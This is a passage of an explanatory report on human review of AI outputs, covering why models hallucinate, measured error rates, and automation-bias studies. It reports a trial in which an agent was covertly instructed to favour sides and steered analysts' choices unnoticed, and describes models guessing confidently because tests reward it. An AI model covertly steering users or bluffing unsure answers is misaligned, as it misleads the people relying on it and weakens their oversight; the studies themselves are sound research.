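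The account does show why a low detection rate can understate what reviewers contribute. Suppose an outdated instruction puts the same wrong deadline into 40 letters a day, and clerks have a 30% chance of catching the error in each letter. If they correct the letters they catch but tell no one, about 28 wrong letters still go out each day. But if the chances are independent, the probability that no clerk notices the error in any of the 40 letters is 0.7⁴⁰, or less than one in a million. A clerk who notices it can then stop the error everywhere by telling colleagues and the developer. Reporting doesn't help if no clerk knows the right deadline, or if an error occurs only once.

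### Proof, limits and protected time

Sceptics want proof that a reviewer catches errors before anyone relies on the review. To meet their own limit of 50 wrong letters, the insurer's directors need a detection rate of at least 75%. They could test this by planting errors among the day's letters. If clerks caught 30 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval would be about 21% to 39%, which would rule out the manager's 80%. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing reviewers' detection rates under their normal load and when they have enough time. If the clerks do well only when they have enough time, the insurer should reduce their load before blaming them.

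If the clerks fail even with enough time, the insurer should limit what the model does. It could use the model only for letters in which an error does little harm, or have clerks write the letters themselves. Bainbridge was stricter about plants that can fail within seconds, arguing that nobody should build one if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

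To protect reviewers' time, Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's load, and pausing lower-priority agents or adding reviewers when the work exceeds that limit. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent or undo its actions. Mitchell and colleagues would add breaks and rotation, remove targets that reward volume, and prevent people from approving outputs they benefit from. They accept that measuring reviewers' behaviour is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a clerk who knows that the software records reading time can leave a letter open without reading it.

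Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving a share of decisions for people, to maintain their skills. If the insurer's clerks wrote 5% of the letters from scratch, at ten minutes each, this would take about 83 hours a day. That is a lot of time to spend preventing a loss of skill that researchers have not firmly established. But the insurer could also use these letters to check regularly whether its clerks or the model make more mistakes.

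## How often outputs are wrong, and whether a reader can tell

The imaginary insurer's 2% error rate is invented, and no single real figure can replace it. Published rates range from under 2% to more than a third, depending on the task, the product and what the testers counted as wrong. How models come to make false statements partly explains this range.

### Why models hallucinate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as the birthday is in autumn.

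Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace such answers to the two stages of a model's training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. They prove that this normally leads to errors even if every sentence in the text is true.

Their proof compares writing a statement with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test set in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and count the model as accepting any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. If m is the share of statements it misclassifies, then

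the model's own error rate ≥ 2m − v − δ.

Here v is the number of valid statements divided by the number of wrong ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays, v is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and δ is small because pretraining pushes it towards zero. A model that misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays will therefore get nearly 20% or more wrong when it writes its own.

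Some errors are unavoidable for facts that follow no pattern. A stranger's birthday can't be worked out from other people's, so if the date wasn't in the training text, a model can only guess. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the text gives an estimate of how many are missing from it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Likewise, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect that there are many more they haven't seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will seldom get Einstein's wrong, because that date appears many times.

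The renewal dates of the insurer's customers are probably not in the training text, so the model can get them right only by reading them in the claim file. If the file lacks a date, the model may generate a plausible one.

Other errors occur because a model is badly suited to the task. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". Language models process text in chunks, such as EEP and SEE, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text.

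Some theoretical definitions of hallucination exclude falsehoods that a model repeats from its training text. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no notion of truth beyond the source text. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, so copying one of Wikipedia's mistakes wouldn't count.

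### Why models keep guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers could also train a language model to say "I don't know" during post-training, the stage after pretraining. The researchers think models still guess when unsure because developers compare them on tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit.

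On a test without penalties, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth a tenth of a mark on average, and an honest "I don't know" is worth nothing, so guessing always pays. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions. A right answer would earn one point, abstaining would earn none, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

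p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. The table shows what this means for a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

A deployer can work out its own threshold in the same way. If the insurer gains €1 for each correct letter sent without review and loses €200 for each wrong one, the penalty is 200 times the reward, so t is about 99.5%. Tests that don't penalise wrong answers give developers no reason to build a model that declines to answer when its confidence is below that level.

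This account of the incentive is persuasive, but it shows only what the best strategy on such tests would be, not how much of any particular model's hallucination comes from its developer's choice of tests.

### Error rates in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual recall with open questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and it penalises wrong answers. A wrong answer cancels out a right one, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting led the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and gave partial answers or none to the other 9%.

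Several error rates can be calculated from this result. Claude was wrong on 12% of all questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, and Claude's rate was nearly 60%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 4%, so it rarely gave a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one. A model can do well on this measure without answering many questions correctly, since one that refused every question would score 0%.

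Giving a model a document to work from removes much of the need for recall, but models still add things that aren't in the document. The software company Vectara tests how faithfully models summarise a text. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a blog post, lists the hallucination rates Vectara found for March 2026: 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10.8% for GPT-5.2 and 12.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 had scored 1.4% on an earlier version of the test, but the two versions aren't comparable because Vectara switched to texts chosen to challenge even the most advanced models. The four models listed for March have since had successors, which may do better.

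The quality of chatbots' answers to health questions depends heavily on how the user asks. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a study of 250 chatbot answers. Reviewers rated 32% of the answers to open-ended questions highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed ones, according to AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026). These rates are not current. According to ScienceAlert, the researchers used free chatbots from February 2025 and wrote their questions to provoke errors. The gap still matters to a deployer whose supplier quotes a multiple-choice score, because patients mostly ask open questions.

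*Benchmarking Legal Hallucination Detection*, a paper from a Princeton laboratory, reports that the rate of invented citations in legal research did not fall consistently from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o to GPT-5.

Long tasks done by agents are the hardest to summarise in one number, because the finished work contains many statements and decisions. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a test from Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers. One task has 57 criteria, and the agent fails if it misses any of them. If an agent had an independent 99% chance of meeting each criterion, it would complete the task only 56% of the time. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) applies the same rule to 120 private tasks. Artificial Analysis has since added a check for hallucinations, so work that meets every criterion still scores zero if it contains a material hallucination.

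Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). This programming test measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the agent's change. They might reject working code because it would be hard to maintain, so the score isn't directly comparable with Claude's 12% on factual questions, which measures a different fault.

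### Seven chatbots and the US midterms

The most useful recent test for a deployer concerns voting in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions resemble what voters ask.

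In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or got a fact wrong, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. An organisation that assumed a 14% error rate for its product could therefore substantially overestimate or underestimate the actual rate.

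The companies' replies appeared in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026). Anthropic said that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic's reply is less reassuring for companies that build products on Claude than for voters, because those companies usually use the developer interface. They should test their systems there, with the safeguards their products will have.

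An error rate also leaves out people who get no answer. When the researchers asked in Spanish, 32% of attempts ended in a refusal, a fault or no response, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

Other tests of chatbots on elections in the same year produced very different numbers. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of the answers on voting were incomplete or outdated. Testers differ on whether to count incomplete answers, and counting them raises the total. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), for example, treats completeness as part of accuracy. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error. When the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources,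 90% of the answers failed.

Error rates depend on the subject as well as on the definition of an error. In Forum AI's study, the error rate was 26% for questions whose answers change little and 44% for breaking news, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. The insurer might find a similar gap between letters about its standing rules and letters sent in the week after a flood.

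### What it takes to see an error

The insurer needs to know both how often errors occur and how easily a reader can spot them, because a wrong deadline that looks right is much more dangerous than one any clerk would notice. It helps to sort errors by what a reader has to do to detect them.

Some of the best examples come from *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a Washington Post article for which six chatbots wrote more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. The times in the table are rough estimates, not measurements.

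| What the reader has to do | Example | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Read the output | A model counts two or three Ds in DEEPSEEK | A few seconds |
| Open a reliable source | ChatGPT lists a Missouri Senate race that is not on the ballot | Two or three minutes |
| Redo the work | An agent misjudges the risk of a takeover after reading eight contracts | Most of a working day |
| Notice what is missing | A voter guide does not name the congressional district | Seconds with a checklist; perhaps 15 minutes without one |

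A reader who opens the source a model cites may still miss an error. Schaul and Duncan found that the chatbots often got their errors from inaccurate websites, which themselves seemed to be partly AI-generated. A voter who followed the link could have found the same mistake there. To catch the invented Missouri race, the voter would have needed the state's own list of candidates. Invented references, including the case citations that lawyers have filed in court, are easier to expose because there is no document to open. They are also common. In the health study, according to AIhub, no chatbot produced one fully accurate list of references in 25 attempts.

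The takeover, a fictional $458 million purchase, is a task from Harvey's test. The agent has to find the contract clauses that take effect when a company changes owner, and then judge how risky the deal is. If its memo rates the risk too low, a reader may not be able to tell from the wording. A lawyer who spends 45 minutes on each of the eight contracts would need six hours to check the rating, not counting the other documents.

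Redoing the work can also be quick, if the reader thinks to do it. Kalai and colleagues' paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2 points, but the correct figure is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3. The sentence reads well, and only someone who does the division will notice the error.

Omissions can be very easy or very hard to notice. The chatbots in the Post's test failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time, an omission that is obvious to anyone who knows that a voter guide should name it. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI, found that their answers were becoming more accurate but were still incomplete, for example in failing to direct voters to official sources. A voter who reads a correct answer about postal ballots has no reason to suspect that a link to an official source is missing.

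These differences limit how many errors review can catch. The insurer's clerks have three minutes for each letter, which is enough to read it and look up a date in the claim file. Suppose that of the day's 200 wrong letters, 20 contain errors that are visible on reading, 80 contain errors that checking the file would reveal, 60 contain errors that only a fresh assessment of the claim would show, and 40 leave something out. Even a clerk who never lost concentration would catch only the first two groups, which make up 50% of the wrong letters. A perfect checklist would also catch the 40 omissions, raising the figure to 70%, but the directors need 75% to keep wrong letters below 50 a day. To catch more, the clerks would need more time or a different task.

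### Whether better models make review unnecessary

People who expect review to become unnecessary can point to strong evidence that error rates are falling for factual recall. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its test of factual recall in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. A year later the best score was 67, after the company had removed questions that had become too easy. The evidence is weaker for other tasks. The legal study found no consistent fall in error rates up to GPT-5, and Vectara changed its test, so its older and newer rates are hard to compare.

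This progress alone does not mean that nobody needs to review the outputs. If the insurer's error rate fell from 2% to 0.2% while it sent ten times as many letters, customers would still receive 200 wrong letters a day. Under the cost rule, the insurer might then send more of its routine letters without review, but not those that refuse medical treatment.

A common reply is that the remaining errors are harder to notice. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) argues that users easily catch obvious hallucinations, while plausible citations and mostly correct summaries get past them. One good reason to expect this is that developers can most easily fix the mistakes that users see and report. Reasoning models, for example, have largely stopped miscounting letters, an error any reader could spot. States United also found that answers became more accurate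 but stayed incomplete, which fits this pattern.

The evidence that the remaining errors are harder to see is indirect, though. Models were writing fluent falsehoods long before 2026, so convincing errors are not new. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to sort the errors of an older and a newer model on the same task by what it took to find them, then check whether hidden errors made up a larger share of the newer model's. None of these tests did that. Measurements so far support the claim that error rates are falling on some tasks, but it is only a reasonable guess that the remaining errors are harder to see.

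If the guess is right, reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors even as customers receive far fewer wrong letters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an older model makes 100 obvious errors and 100 hidden ones a day, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the hidden ones. They stop 110 errors and miss 90. A newer model makes only 10 obvious errors and 40 hidden ones, and the same reviewers stop 17 and miss 33. The detection rate has fallen from 55% to 34%, so a manager who still assumed 55% would expect only 22 or 23 of the 50 errors to get through. The insurer could watch for this by recording, for every error it finds in its samples, whether the reader saw it at once, had to open the file, or had to work through the claim again.

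## Whether reviewers catch the errors put in front of them

Reviewers also miss errors that are put in front of them. The more often they do, the less effectively human review protects the customer from the model's errors.

Suppose the imaginary insurer's clerks catch 60% of the 200 wrong letters that the model writes each day, stopping 120 and missing 80. If their detection rate falls to 30%, they stop 60 and miss 140, so 75% more customers receive a wrong letter even though the model is no worse. To get back to 80 missed letters at that detection rate, the insurer would need a model with an error rate of about 1.1% instead of 2%. Managers could easily overlook the fall in detection, since the clerks would approve as many letters an hour as before, or more.

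### Attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes automation bias more to lapses of attention than to mistakes in weighing evidence. On this account, the clerk often never weighs the draft against the claim file. Because a finished draft seems to answer the question already, the clerk looks at less of the file, or opens the right page without taking in the date on it, which a log of opened pages would not reveal.

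The habit also tends to strengthen itself, because skipping the check nearly always turns out well. If 2% of letters are wrong, a clerk who stops opening the claim file has an even chance of approving 34 letters in a row without an error. When one does get through, the complaint may arrive weeks later and go to somebody else, so the clerk's own experience makes the check seem unnecessary.

### Rare errors

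People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and know it best from visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. One explanation is that people adjust how suspicious something has to look before they act on it.

Suppose that 60% of wrong letters look suspicious to a clerk, and that 5% of good ones do too. The chance that a suspicious letter really is wrong is

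p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of letters that are wrong, s the share of wrong letters that look suspicious, and f the share of good letters that look suspicious.

| Share of letters that are wrong | Chance that a suspicious letter is wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 92% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

When 2% of letters are wrong, as at the insurer, a clerk who opens the file for every suspicious letter finds nothing wrong four times out of five. Clerks will probably start to ignore mild suspicions. If they come to open the file only for the most suspicious letters, which include 30% of the wrong ones and 1% of the good ones, together they make 158 checks a day instead of 610 and miss 60 more errors. They now need a stronger suspicion before they check, probably without noticing the change, though they can still tell good letters from bad as well as before.

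This would reduce the benefit of a better model. If the error rate halved to 1% and the rarity of errors halved the detection rate from 60% to 30%, 70 wrong letters would go out each day instead of 80. These figures are invented, and the effect, which psychologists know from studies of people searching pictures, may be weaker or stronger when people read prose. It should also matter less for checks that don't depend on suspicion, such as when a clerk looks up every deadline, however sound the letter seems.

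### Physicians with flawed advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether people who know about AI's weaknesses still follow its mistakes. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

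Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written case descriptions. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources, but did not have to. For 22 randomly chosen physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other 22 received unaltered recommendations.

*Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the trial's public registration, describes the scoring. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, for their final choice, and for sensible next steps. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

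| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of wrong recommendations, because half the cases in the second group had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the whole raw gap in first-choice diagnoses came from the three cases with flawed advice, where it would have been about 29 points. The physicians would then have reached the right diagnosis in about 62% of those three cases, which is far from blind acceptance. But some of them may never have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of the participants in each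 group consulted ChatGPT.

Participants were still quite prone to error after 20 hours of training. Because all of them had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped. Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard on 72 physicians with AI training.

### Wrong information from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information has this effect whatever its source. A physician who reads a confident but mistaken referral letter may also make the wrong diagnosis, and nobody would call that automation bias.

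The trial cannot answer them, because both groups had their advice from ChatGPT. To decide the matter, researchers would need a group of physicians who received the same wrong recommendations, word for word, under the name of a human colleague. They would also need a group who received the correct recommendations under that name, since physicians might treat a colleague's good advice differently too. The part of the effect that is due to automation would then be

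(score with right AI advice − score with wrong AI advice) − (score with right human advice − score with wrong human advice).

If a colleague's errors lower physicians' scores by 14 points, as the AI's errors did, then the AI has no additional effect, and Zwaan and colleagues are right. If a colleague's errors lower scores by only 5 points, the other 9 points are due to the AI.

The trial also lacked a group without any advice, so its 11.6-point gap combines any harm from bad recommendations with the loss of the help that good ones would have given. For example, if unaided physicians would have scored 73%, the flawed advice neither helped nor harmed them on average, but if they would have scored 80%, it made them clearly worse.

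Whether clerks follow wrong suggestions from any source or mainly from AI affects an insurer's choice of remedy, even though a customer with a wrong letter has the same problem either way. If people follow wrong suggestions from any source, warning clerks about AI will do little, and it would make more sense to have them check the file before they see a suggestion. The scale differs in any case, because a model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of drafts, while a mistaken colleague misleads a few people.

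### The same wrong mark under two labels

An experiment with teachers in Greece comes close to the missing comparison. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. The mark was always wrong. Teachers could see which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark by counting. It was either 8 (four correct answers), making the 5 too harsh, or 2 (one correct answer), making it too lenient.

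The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far each mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off, and one who corrected it fully would be 0 points off.

| Average distance from the fair mark | Mark attributed to a colleague | Mark attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

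When the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50) after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and experience. This is the 22% increase given in the paper's summary. Without this adjustment, the difference between the two averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the interval (−0.63 to 0.41) doesn't exclude an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

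The experiment's main measure was the average distance from the fair mark, not how many teachers left the 5 unchanged. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), an article from the university of one of the researchers, instead describes the result as a lower likelihood of correction. The article also reports that teachers corrected lenient mistakes at similar rates whoever had made them. However, under either label, teachers' marks ended up further from the fair mark on lenient errors than on harsh ones.

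The first column of the table is the most informative for the dispute about the physicians. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark were still 1.38 points out on average, and the AI label added only 0.2 or 0.3. Most of the remaining error was therefore there without any mention of AI, so Zwaan and colleagues seem to be mostly right, though not entirely, since the label did add some error. This is less certain because no group marked the work without seeing a suggested mark, so some of the 1.38 points may reflect the teachers' own standards. Physicians making a diagnosis might also respond to the label differently.

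The experiment also bears on whether inattention explains why reviewers miss errors. The teachers had one short task, with each answer already marked right or wrong. If inattention were the whole explanation, they should have treated a harsh mark the same way under both labels, unless the label itself made them look less closely.

Megalokonomou explains the effect in terms of credibility, telling Monash Business School, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." A statistical analysis in the paper attributes 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks to teachers' views of the grader's ability and 47% to their views of its responsibility. The shares overlap, so they total more than 100%. The researchers treat them as suggestive because teachers gave these views only after seeing whether the mark was attributed to a colleague or to AI. The explanation also fits poorly with another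 finding in the paper. Even when the mark was harsh, teachers thought the supposed colleague more able than the AI, although the difference was smaller than for lenient marks, and it is hard to see why they would defer more to a grader they thought less able.

The label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It had no clear effect among the others. The researchers advise caution in comparing these groups because the ranges of uncertainty overlap for some of them, but there is no sign that being comfortable with technology protected anyone. Scepticism did not protect the teachers either, since on average they were slightly unwilling to let AI do their marking.

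For the insurer, a lenient error is an undeserved payment and a harsh one is a wrongful refusal, which can hurt customers more. Clerks might respond to refusals as teachers respond to low marks, which is a good reason to measure separately how often they catch each kind of error.

### Deference on judgment calls

Unlike the tasks given to the teachers and physicians, much professional work involves choices with no right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The underlying paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption with 50 professional analysts who specialise in inferring cause and effect from data.

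The analysts worked with the programming agent Claude Code to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to extend or discontinue an advisory service for its farms. They had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each choice and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, the researchers gave the agent its side in a hidden instruction, which also told it to stay honest and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

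The analysts chose the option the agent favoured in 86% of the decisions about method, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86% versus 14%). When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

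Some of this may be reasonable. An analyst who accepts a sound argument has done nothing wrong, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the participants were persuaded or just went along. But a different coin flip would usually have led the same analyst to make the opposite choice and justify it just as sincerely.

According to KIberblick, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even when analysts had already taken a position, they switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed.

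The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a course when the agent favoured it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent's influence seems to have reached the recommendation mainly through the earlier analytical decisions. The choice of measure and method affects the productivity estimate, which largely determines whether the service passes. IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the cooperative's board wanted to see productivity rise by about 3–4% before it extended the service. In a further analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, the sides assigned to the agent on the analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

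### How a judgment call differs from an error

Everyone would agree that a wrong deadline is an error, so the insurer can plant 100 of them and count how many its clerks catch. It can't do this with judgment calls, because careful clerks might disagree about the right answer. Suppose a policy covers storm damage but not flood damage, and a gale drives the sea into a customer's kitchen. If the model's draft refuses the claim and the clerk agrees, a second reader will find a defensible reading of the policy and no error. The insurer can't calculate a detection rate for such cases, even though the model's draft may have set how it treats every similar claim.

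The analysts' work shows that AI can reduce errors and still influence judgment calls. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A manager who tracked only errors and hours would miss the influence on judgment calls. An organisation might sensibly accept some of that influence in exchange for fewer errors and faster work, provided it knows that it is doing so.

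Second opinions also become less useful. If two analysts independently make four choices, each between two equally likely options, they agree on all four one time in 16. If both use an agent that favours the same options, and each follows it 86% of the time, they agree on any one choice about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²) and on all four about a third of the time. A director who receives two matching reports would take the match as confirmation, although much of the agreement would come from the shared agent.

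The agent in the trial had instructions to take sides, which agents used at work usually lack. But when the researchers ran it without them, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. A model's ordinary preferences could therefore have a similar influence, and they would push all its users in the same direction, whereas the coin flips pushed people in both directions.

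The trial covered one task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third of them had at most two years of professional experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Zwaan and colleagues' objection applies here too, because the trial compared agents that favoured opposite sides and did not compare an agent with a persuasive colleague. KIberblick makes a similar point by linking the result to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number or proposal comes first. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974.

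The insurer could copy the trial's design to find out whether its clerks defer in this way. For claims that the policy doesn't clearly settle, it could choose at random whether the model drafts an acceptance or a refusal, then see how often the clerk's decision matches the draft. Using invented claims would avoid letting chance affect a real customer's payout.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

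Other experts give a machine's advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes saw only the image and sometimes also saw an AI's probabilities for various conditions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgment of five experienced chest radiologists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.

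The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, so most of them could have done better by copying it. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy did improve when they saw the clinical history, which the AI did not have.

The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, becoming more accurate when those predictions were confident and less accurate when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own readings, although both came largely from the same image.

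A simplified version of the calculation shows how these mistakes interact. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A radiologist who combines two pieces of evidence arrives at

final odds = starting odds × H × Aᵇ,

where H is the strength of the radiologist's own evidence, A the strength of the AI's, and b the weight the radiologist gives the AI. Full weight is b = 1, and automation neglect means that b is less than 1.

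Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that raises the chance to 40%, which means that H is 6. The AI also gives 40%, based on the same shadow. Its prediction adds no information, so A should be 1 and the right answer is still 40%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence also uses 6 for A and gets 80%. One who makes the same mistake but gives the prediction half weight (b = ½) gets 62%. In this example, giving the AI less weight partly offsets the double counting, but the radiologist would still have been more accurate without the AI.

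Agarwal and colleagues show that automation neglect alone would not cause harm. A radiologist who underweighted the AI but allowed for the shared evidence would still benefit from it, though less than possible. Assistance can be worse than none when the radiologist counts that evidence twice. Reviewers of language-model drafts can easily make the same mistake. If a clerk doubts a claim because of a note in the file, and the model drafts a refusal because of the same note, the draft is not a second reason to refuse.

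In an interview with Krass for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (2025), Moehring said that the radiologists judged their own evidence roughly correctly, unlike the overconfident fact-checkers whom Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky had studied. Moehring attributed this to the radiologists' long practice in reading X-rays. Both experiments used AI that gave a probability, but Moehring pointed out that researchers lack a comparable standard for how much weight a person should give generated text.

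### When people defer and when they overrule

Reviewers do not always trust machines too much, so telling them to be more sceptical does not always help. That advice would have made the radiologists worse on the cases where the AI was confident, because they already gave it too little weight there. They lacked a sense of when the AI had something to add.

The studies differed in the form of the AI's advice. The radiologists and fact-checkers, who made too little use of the AI, saw a probability. The physicians and analysts, who followed it too far, got recommendations in words, and the analysts' came with arguments. An argument gives people something to agree with and repeat, which a probability alone does not. The teachers fit this pattern less well, because they saw only a number and many still stayed close to it. The studies also differed in their tasks, their participants and the age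 of the AI, so the form of the advice is a plausible but unproven explanation for the different results. Researchers could test it by giving radiologists the same predictions with and without a written rationale.

It also seems to matter whether people have evidence of their own before they see the machine's answer. Radiologists could look at the image and form a view, whereas most of the analysts had not taken a position when the agent presented one. An early opinion helps less when the agent argues well for a different answer, since analysts who had already taken a position still gave it up in 60% of the decisions where the agent disagreed.

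Expertise in the task may help people resist bad work, but familiarity with AI apparently does not. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports on 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an AI agent for a data-science assessment. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. People with more data-science expertise more often left part of it unfinished so that they could scrutinise the agent's output. In Anthropic's trial, however, IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. These results are compatible if expertise helps people recognise an invalid method but gives them no reason to reject a valid one chosen by coin flip. This explanation is still a guess, because the studies had only 20 and 50 participants.

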